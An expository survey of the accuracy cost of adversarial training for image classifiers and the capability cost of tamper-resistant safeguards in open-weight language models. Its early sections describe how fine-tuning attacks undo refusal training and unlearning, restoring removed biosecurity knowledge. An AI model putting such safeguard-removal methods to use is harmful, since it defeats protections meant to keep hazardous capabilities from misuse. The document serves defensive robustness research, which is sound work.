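# What robustness costs: accuracy loss in adversarial training and capability loss in tamper-resistant language models

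## Hostile inputs, hostile fine-tuning and the costs of resisting them

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working as intended when someone tries to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which an attacker can mislead by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Newer research concerns language models that anyone can download. An attacker can alter these models directly, usually by training them further on material the attacker chooses. Developers can train some resistance to either kind of attack into a model, but the resistant models have tended to perform worse at their ordinary tasks. Both settings raise the questions of how large this loss is and whether it is avoidable.

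### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier is a function that turns pixels into a label. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on an image x whose correct label is y, and ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over the training images. The usual measure of success is standard accuracy, the share of unmodified test images the model classifies correctly.

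A model with high standard accuracy can still misclassify adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to cause an error. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget, ε, and state it in a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker may shift every pixel by up to 8 levels. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget.

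The standard defence is adversarial training, in which each training step replaces the original inputs with the worst perturbed versions that a search can find. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this as two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the permitted change to an input that most raises the loss for fixed weights. In the outer problem, the defender chooses weights that keep even that worst loss small.

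They used projected gradient descent for the inner problem. The search starts at a random point within the budget and computes how the loss responds to each pixel. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any pixel that has moved outside the budget to its edge, and repeats. The developer trains the model on the resulting images as though they were ordinary training data.

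Such a search can miss the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attacks will not do much better. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower.

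### Open-weight models and tampering

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and change. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. It is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models because it lets a firm or laboratory adapt a general model to its own work, but it is also the main way to attack them.

Developers train two kinds of safeguard into the weights of language models. Refusal training makes the model decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge, so that a user who gets past the refusals still learns nothing useful. The provider of a closed model can also filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and withdraw a faulty version. Releasing the weights openly removes most of these protections. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*,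 Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that users can trivially disable external filters and that nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

The only remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the weights, and fine-tuning can change any of those weights. Each training step adjusts them to lower the loss on the new data, so if those data contain the behaviour that a safeguard suppresses, training undoes the suppression. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. An unlearning method called RMU lowered the model's score on a four-choice test of biosecurity knowledge from 70.5% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, the average score was back to 64.9%. The unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge,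 or at least left it very easy to relearn.

Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes) to remove a safeguard. Fine-tuning is the most studied form. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also count accidental tampering, in which a developer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and erodes its safeguards. Developers still rarely test for tampering before release. In 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and reported the results in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a comparable test.

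Casper and colleagues also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make undoing them more laborious. Even a model that never saw hazardous material in training could learn it afterwards. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, judged by how well a safeguard survives a stated kind and amount of tampering. One measure is recovery time, the number of fine-tuning steps needed to bring a removed capability back to a set level. This scale has a natural upper limit, because an attacker who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch does not need the safeguarded one. Tamirisa and colleagues leave such attackers out of their threat model.

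### The two defence problems side by side

Written as formulas, the defender's problem for inputs and the defender's problem for weights look like this:

$$\text{Inputs:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

$$\text{Weights:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

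In the problem for inputs, δ is the attacker's change to the image and 𝔼 is an average, here over images and their labels. The problem for weights comes from Tamirisa and colleagues, whose method, TAR, applies adversarial training to weights instead of inputs. In this problem, *a* is a simulated attack, a procedure that takes the model's weights and returns tampered ones, and 𝒜 is the set of attacks the developer simulates. The safety loss L_TR is high when the tampered model shows the capability the developer wanted to remove. The retain loss L_retain measures how badly the model does on ordinary data before any attack. The developer sets the two λs to balance these two aims.

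The adversarial training objective for images has no separate term for ordinary performance and does not strictly need one. The permitted perturbations include making no change, so the worst-case loss on an image is never lower than the ordinary loss, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on the ordinary loss. But the weights that minimize this bound generally differ from those that minimize the ordinary loss, and the difference can reduce standard accuracy. The safety loss used against weight tampering sets no such bound. As Tamirisa and colleagues note, a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the model with noise. Only the retain term rules this out, so in setting its weighting the developer directly chooses how much ability to give up.

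The image objective also takes a maximum over every change within the budget, so a value near zero would guarantee that no permitted attack works. The weight objective averages over the attacks the developer thought to simulate, so a low value is evidence about those attacks and possibly about similar ones. The budget for an image attack is a norm on the change, while a tamperer's budget is money and computing time, for instance 500 steps of fine-tuning.

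### Measuring the costs

For image classifiers, the main drawback of adversarial training is lower standard accuracy than the same network reaches with ordinary training. For language models, the counterpart is capability loss, the general ability that the released model loses because of the safeguard. Researchers usually measure it with multiple-choice tests. Retain accuracy is the score on knowledge that the model should keep, and forget accuracy is the score on knowledge that the developer wants removed.

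The common test for retained knowledge is MMLU, which has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues assembled it for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Random guessing yields 25% on average. People without special training, recruited online, scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%.

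Researchers commonly use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to test for the knowledge they want to remove. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security; the version that Tamirisa and colleagues used has 3,668. The benchmark is a proxy because its questions cover knowledge that borders on hazardous knowledge or leads up to it, since a public list of the dangerous facts would itself be a hazard. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model could help, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public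 questions, before and after unlearning.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, still pairs the two tests, using WMDP to measure what the model forgot and MMLU to measure what it kept. Scores on both need careful interpretation because guessing alone gives 25%. TAR lowered retain accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points across three hazard domains, from about 68% to about 57%, which is a loss of roughly a quarter of the model's original score above chance.

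An average can also hide a large loss in one subject. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but scores in virology and computer security dropped steeply. With 57 equally weighted subjects, a 40-point drop in one lowers the average by only 0.7 points. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor measure of whether a model can still hold a conversation. Another method in the same comparison left Zephyr-7B with 45.2% on MMLU, well above chance, but its score on MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible score.

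Hossain and colleagues use MMLU-Pro, a related test, as their only measure of ability. They justify this by reporting that when tampering lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, scores on tests of conversation, instruction-following, mathematics and coding fell as much in 79–89% of cases. This is reassuring about large drops, but it does not rule out damage that leaves the MMLU-Pro score unchanged.

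A safeguard can also reduce a released model's benign fine-tunability, which is how well and how fast it learns harmless new tasks compared with the same model without the safeguard. Tests of the model's present knowledge would not detect this loss. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts and raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, with little return of the removed biosecurity knowledge. The model could therefore still learn, but without the same run on an unprotected model, it is impossible to tell from those figures how much the safeguard reduced its learning.

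Robustness also takes extra training compute, which the developer spends once. Adversarial training on images requires a new search for adversarial inputs at every update. If the search takes *k* gradient steps, each update takes roughly *k* + 1 times as much compute as an ordinary one. Simulating attacks on weights takes even more, because each attack is a short training run. TAR used 750 updates on biosecurity, each with a simulated attack of 64 steps, for a total of 48,000 simulated steps on a model that is small by current standards. Tamirisa and colleagues list the expense of scaling up among the method's limitations.

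### Three meanings of "trade-off"

Researchers who report a trade-off between robustness and accuracy may be making any of three claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another. A little notation keeps them apart. Let A(f) be the accuracy of a model f on ordinary data and R(f) its robustness. Within some set S of models, demanding a level of robustness r costs accuracy when

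$$\max_{f\in S,\;R(f)\ge r} A(f) \;<\; \max_{f\in S} A(f),$$

that is, when the best sufficiently robust model in the set is less accurate than the best model overall. The claims differ in what S contains.

A *method-specific* loss is the drop in performance when one training procedure is run with the defence rather than without it. Measurement is enough to establish such a loss, as with TAR's 10.6 points. It doesn't show whether another procedure would have done better, because the experiment didn't test the alternatives.

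A *resource-limited* loss is one that no training procedure can avoid with a given amount of data and number of parameters. More data or a larger network might reduce it. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unmodified images correctly. This suggests that small networks suffer a resource-limited loss, but does not prove it, because the experiments tested only some training procedures.

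An *intrinsic* loss is one that no possible function from inputs to outputs can avoid, even the best one that unlimited data and computing power could find. Experiments alone cannot establish such a loss, because they test only some of the possible functions, so a proof about the task is needed. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives one for a simple classification problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict even with infinite data. A single model that was both accurate and robust enough would refute a claim of intrinsic loss for its task. If no such model exists, the only way to avoid the loss is to change the task, for instance by allowing the attacker a smaller budget.

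The same division works for language models if A stands for the released model's general ability and R for its tamper resistance, but the loss of ability can come from two sources. The first is the removal of knowledge. If a virology exam tests some of the knowledge that a developer wants removed, a model without that knowledge can do well on it only by luck, whether or not anyone tampers with the weights. This part of the loss is intrinsic to removing the knowledge. Making the removal last may reduce ability further, but a drop in MMLU accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether it does.

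## 2014 to 2019: robust image classifiers turn out less accurate

The researchers who first described adversarial examples hoped that training on them would make classifiers more accurate. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into its training data. Its test error fell below 1.2%. Networks of the same size had error rates of 1.6% with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both techniques are regularisers, which keep a network from memorising its training images, and training on adversarial examples seemed to be a better regulariser than either. But finding the examples was slow, and the gain appeared only when Szegedy and colleagues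 also perturbed the outputs of the network's internal layers.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the search cheap. They argued that neural networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so that thousands of tiny pixel changes, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output. If so, a single gradient calculation should be enough to find a damaging perturbation:

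$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the original and perturbed images equal weight in training, and tested the result on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. Error on unperturbed test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network, it fell from 1.14% under ordinary training to an average of 0.782% over five adversarial training runs. Error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

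Accuracy and robustness had therefore improved together, although the gains in ordinary accuracy were only 10 to 36 test images. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that adversarial training should harm a model that underfits, meaning one that cannot fit even its training data well, because it makes the underfitting worse.

### The first losses

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a large network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and replaced half the images in each batch with one-step adversarial examples. Standard accuracy fell by 0.8 points, from 78.4% to 77.6%. A deeper network lost 0.6 points. They suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps when a network has memorised a small dataset. On ImageNet, even the best networks of the time still made many errors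 on their training images, so further regularisation raised those errors by more than it narrowed the gap between training and test performance.

The accuracy loss also depended on the share of adversarial examples. With 4 in each batch of 32, standard accuracy was 78.3%, about the same as with none. When all 32 were adversarial, it was 76.3%.

The network gained very little protection in return for this small loss of accuracy. At a budget of 16 brightness levels, it correctly classified 73.9% of images under a one-step attack, but only 1.5% under an attack that took many small steps. Part of the apparent robustness could be an artefact. When Kurakin and colleagues trained on the fast gradient sign method, accuracy was higher on the attacked images (87.0%) than on the unmodified ones (76.6%). The method uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and they concluded that the network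 had learned to recognise the traces this leaves in the image. They also tried training on multi-step examples, but accuracy on unmodified images dropped significantly and the network did not become robust. They thought much larger models might be necessary.

### Projected gradient descent training

Mądry and colleagues got multi-step training to work the following year, using larger networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their projected gradient descent search took seven steps of 2 brightness levels within a budget of 8. In symbols, each step from the random starting point is

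$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size and Π_ε returns the image to the permitted range. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of one step of size ε from the original image. On MNIST, with brightness running from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01.

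The weight update treats the perturbed images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true worst case. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

| Data and network | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
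|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.2% | 6.4% or less |
| MNIST | Projected gradient descent | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, narrow | Projected gradient descent | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Projected gradient descent | 87.3% | 45.8% |

This was real robustness, but it lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. The narrow network lost 13.3 points. Making the layers ten times wider reduced the loss to 7.9 points, but raised robust accuracy by only about 2 points. With one-step training at the same perturbation budget, the wide network lost 4.9 points of standard accuracy and still classified no images correctly under the multi-step attack.

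The accuracy loss on MNIST was probably small because of the dataset more than the method. MNIST images are almost purely black and white, so a network can discard most small changes by comparing each pixel with a threshold. Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust network and found that its first layer had learned to do this. This simple solution does not work for colour photographs.

### Budgets, batches and the amount of data

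Tsipras and colleagues varied the conditions more systematically. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 92.20% standard accuracy with ordinary training. The table shows the results of adversarial training at three ℓ∞ budgets, with robust accuracy measured at the budget used in training. Half the images in the mixed batches were unmodified.

| Budget (levels out of 255) | Standard, all adversarial | Robust, all adversarial | Standard, mixed | Robust, mixed |
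|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

Standard accuracy fell as the budget grew, under the ℓ2 norm as well. The mixed batches tested whether the network did badly on unmodified images because it never saw any in training. This explained little of the loss on CIFAR-10, where mixing at a budget of 8 raised standard accuracy by 5.2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. It explained most of the loss on MNIST, where standard accuracy at a budget of 0.3 was 97.37% with only adversarial examples and 99.17% with mixed batches, close to the 99.31% of ordinary training. Mixing lowered robust accuracy there by only 0.4 points.

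Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of each dataset, varying the number of images. With few training images, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, more clearly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 or Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad animal classes. The advantage shrank as they added images, and on the full datasets the robust networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones. This largely reconciles the early hope with the later losses. When data are scarce, training a network to ignore small pixel changes gives it useful information that it could not have learned from the images alone. With more data, the same constraint stops it from using faint patterns that help predict the label. The theorem that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial task depends on this mechanism.

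In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) found larger losses on the full ImageNet than Kurakin and colleagues did. Standard accuracy fell from 75.84% to 71.52% for ResNet-50, and from 58.28% to 50.59% for AlexNet, an older network. They used one-step training, but with a small perturbation budget, at which one-step and multi-step attacks tend to find similar perturbations. Their networks also resisted a multi-step attack.

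Their experiments also suggested that the robust networks relied less on texture. When they replaced the textures in the test images but kept the outlines, the robust ResNet-50 classified 11.08% correctly and the ordinary one 6.90%. Both scores are poor, but on normal photographs the ordinary network is the more accurate of the two. This fits the view that ordinary networks get some of their accuracy from fine texture, which an attacker can alter with small changes.

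### TRADES: choosing a point on the curve

In these experiments the trade-off was a side effect, which researchers could adjust only indirectly through the budget or the make-up of the batches. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built it into the training objective. Their method, TRADES, starts from an exact decomposition of a classifier's errors under attack:

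$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The robust error, R_rob, is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under the worst permitted perturbation. It is the sum of two parts. The natural error, R_nat, is the share that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. The boundary error, R_bdy, is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, so an attacker can push them across. For the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the natural error was 12.7% and the robust error 54.2%. The boundary error was therefore 41.5%, so most of the network's failures under attack were on images that it classified correctly without one.

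A computer cannot minimise these errors directly by gradient descent, because a count of mistakes jumps from one value to another and gives no slope to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced both with a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is large for wrong answers and small for confident correct ones. They worked this out for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, where the classifier outputs a number f(x) whose sign is its answer. With φ as the surrogate, they proved that

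$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^{*}_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f) - R^{*}_\varphi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big).$$

Here R_φ is the average of φ(f(x)y) over unmodified images, and a star marks the lowest value any classifier could reach. The first term on the right limits the natural error. The surrogate must be *classification-calibrated*, which means roughly that wrong answers always have a higher loss than the best possible ones. The function ψ⁻¹ then converts excess surrogate loss into a limit on excess mistakes.

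The second term is an upper bound on the boundary error. The product f(x′)f(x) is positive when the classifier gives the original and perturbed images the same label, and zero or negative when the perturbation reaches or crosses the boundary. Since φ(0) is at least 1, every image near the boundary adds at least 1 to the sum, so the average is at least the share of such images.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that the bound is tight in the worst case, because its two sides are almost equal for some data distributions. These results don't prove that accuracy and robustness must conflict, since the decomposition would also hold for a classifier with no errors of either kind. Zhang and colleagues' evidence of a conflict came from a separate toy example and from experiments.

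For more than two classes, TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first part of the training objective is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second part, weighted by 1/λ, measures how far a perturbation can move the network's prediction from its prediction on the original image, without using the correct label. Each update searches for that perturbation by projected gradient descent. The search starts from a tiny random shift because the two predictions agree at the original image, which makes the gradient zero there. As the weight approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary training. In the toy example, a very large weight leads to a classifier that gives every input the same answer, so no attacker can change its output.

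On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031 (about 8 levels out of 255), Zhang and colleagues reported these results:

| Network | Weight 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |
| Wide ResNet | 1 | 88.64% | 48.90% |
| Wide ResNet | 6 | 84.92% | 56.43% |

With ordinary training, the wide network reached 95.29% standard accuracy. On the smaller network, each added point of robust accuracy came with a larger loss of standard accuracy as the weight increased. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced standard accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and reduced standard accuracy by 5. Within that range, the step from 4 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 0.4 points and reduced standard accuracy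 by 1.2.

At a weight of 1, TRADES also did better on both measures than the model of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 87.30% and 47.04% in the same comparison. At least a little of that model's accuracy loss was therefore specific to its training method. However, the advantage in robust accuracy may have come from when training stopped rather than from the new objective. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines as adversarial training continues. Stopping ordinary projected gradient descent training at the peak gave a robust accuracy of 57.7%, slightly above the best published TRADES result. Using the test set to choose the stopping point inflates this figure, but robust accuracy on a separate validation set followed a closely matching curve.

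### Stronger attacks on the same models

All these robust accuracies were upper bounds, and stronger attacks lowered them. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the measured robust accuracy of the Mądry model from 47.04% to 44.04% and that of TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%. On MNIST, the Mądry model fell from 89.62% to 88.50% and TRADES from 95.60% to 92.83%. The loss of standard accuracy was unchanged, so the models had gained slightly less robustness in return than the original papers reported.

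Several rival defences fared much worse under AutoAttack. Of 49 published models without random components, 13 lost more than 10 points of their reported robust accuracy, and 8 of those lost more than 30. Some had seemed to avoid the trade-off, including one with a standard accuracy of 92.82% on CIFAR-10, whose robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. At a budget of 8 levels, every CIFAR-10 model in the comparison with a standard accuracy above 90% had a robust accuracy below 37%, though later models trained with more data and computing power did far better.

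## 2018 to 2020: proofs that accuracy and robustness can conflict

Between 2018 and 2020, theorists looked for proofs that robust classifiers must lose some standard accuracy. Most of them chose artificial tasks simple enough to derive the best possible classifier mathematically, and they often found that the most accurate classifier was not the most robust. The proofs do not establish whether photographs resemble these tasks.

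### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a task with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers, called features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The strong feature, x₁, matches the label with probability p, which is at least one half. The d weak features are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, centred on η when the label is +1 and on −η when it is −1.

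Suppose that p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and d = 10,000. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01. The average therefore has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean in the direction of the wrong label. A classifier that uses only the sign of this average is right about 99.9% of the time.

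An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, twice η, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves the weak features' mean from 0.03y to −0.03y and reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy. With smaller changes, the averaging classifier's accuracy is 93% at ε = 0.015 and 50% at ε = 0.03.

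It would be natural to look for a classifier that combines both kinds of feature and is accurate as well as robust. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none exists. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a small error rate and not a perturbation, and the budget is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof needs only one attack, which shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label. The weak features then have exactly the distribution that they would have if the label were the opposite one. This leaves two kinds of input to consider:

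- The strong and weak features point to the same label. Let c be the probability that the classifier gives the other label.
- They point to different labels. Let s be the probability that the classifier follows the strong feature.

Both probabilities are averages over the two labels. Without an attack, the weak features always point to the correct label. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p, in which case the classifier errs with probability c. Otherwise the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier errs if it follows that feature, which happens with probability s. The standard error is therefore pc + (1 − p)s, which is at most δ by assumption.

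Under the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label. With probability p the strong feature is right, and the classifier succeeds if it follows that feature. With probability 1 − p everything points to the wrong label, and the classifier succeeds only if it gives the other one. Its accuracy under this attack is (1 − p)c + ps, and

$$(1-p)c+ps\;\le\;\frac{p^2}{1-p}\,c+ps\;=\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[pc+(1-p)s\big]\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

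The first step holds because p is at least one half, which makes p²/(1 − p) at least 1 − p. The worst attack within the budget lowers accuracy at least as much as this one, so the limit applies to robust accuracy too.

The strong and weak features conflict in 5% of ordinary inputs, and the weak features are right in those cases. A classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by following the weak features in some of them. Under attack, the same conflict appears in 95% of inputs, but the weak features are wrong. The classifier cannot treat the two situations differently because the inputs look the same.

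With p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19δ:

| Standard accuracy of at least | Robust accuracy of at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the limit in the first line, so no lower limit could hold there. Each further percentage point of standard accuracy lowers the limit on accuracy under attack by 19 points. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the most accurate classifier on ordinary inputs weighs every feature by the evidence it provides. It classifies about 99.95% of ordinary inputs correctly, but less than 1% of inputs under attack.

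This loss is intrinsic because the theorem covers every function from features to labels. But the theorem does not describe how a model's weights represent the function, so it does not apply directly to an attacker who changes the weights.

A second theorem shows how adversarial training produces the loss in linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. The classifiers are trained as soft-margin support vector machines. With η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975, ordinary training on unlimited data gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives exactly p for both. A weak feature with weight w adds ηw, on average, to the score for the correct label, but an attacker can use it to subtract at least 2ηw. Any weight on weak features therefore does more harm than good, so adversarial training sets it to zero.

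For photographs, the critical assumption is that p is less than 1. If the strong feature were never wrong, a classifier could rely on it and be perfectly accurate and robust. So the theorem applies to photographs only if the evidence that survives small pixel changes is sometimes insufficient to identify the object. People hardly notice these changes, which suggests that the evidence is usually sufficient. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when adversarial training removes them. That is plausible, but the loss would then be method-specific or resource-limited, and their theorem would not explain it.

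They also looked for the mechanism in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness. The mechanism therefore operates on real images, at least in linear classifiers. Neural networks can compute much more complicated features, however, and they lost very little standard accuracy on MNIST when trained adversarially.

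### Alternating stripes

Zhang and colleagues gave a smaller example in the paper that introduced TRADES. The input is a single number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The correct label alternates between −1 and +1 on consecutive segments of width ε.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

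The classifier that reproduces the stripes makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can always change its answer because every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

No other classifier can do better than the constant one under attack. Suppose the number of stripes is even, and pair each point x in a −1 stripe with the point x + ε in the next stripe. To withstand every attack on x, a classifier must output −1 everywhere within ε of x, including at x + ε. But to classify x + ε correctly, it must output +1 there. It therefore fails on at least one point of every pair, so its robust error is at least one half.

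The loss is again intrinsic, this time 50 points. It depends on two assumptions: opposite classes touch, and the budget is as wide as a stripe. A permitted change can then move an input to where the other label is correct, but robustness is still defined as predicting the original label. The budgets used for photographs are supposed to be too small for this, since a cat is still recognisable after each pixel shifts by 8 levels out of 255. If the classes were more than 2ε apart, one classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) report in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes are separated in this way.

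### The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) extends the pairing argument beyond stripes and derives a formula for the lowest possible robust error on any task with two equally common classes.

If two images from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move each by at most ε to the point halfway between them. Any label a classifier gives that point is wrong for at least one of the two images. Now form as many such pairs as possible, using each image at most once. Each pair forces at least one error. With 2,000 images in each of two classes and 200 pairs, any classifier gets at least 200 of the 4,000 images wrong under attack, so its robust error is at least 5%.

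Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible, extends this to classes with infinitely many possible inputs. Matching an input from one class with an input from the other costs 0 if they lie within 2ε of each other, and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost of matching the whole of one class with the whole of the other, then

$$\min_f\; R_{\text{rob}}(f)=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

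The quantity 1 − C is the largest share of each class that can form conflicting pairs. The pairing argument proves that the robust error cannot be lower than the formula's value. The harder part of the theorem is proving that some classifier reaches it. For the stripes, C is 0 and the lowest robust error is 50%. For the strong and weak features, with p = 0.95 and a budget of 0.06, the formula gives 5%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

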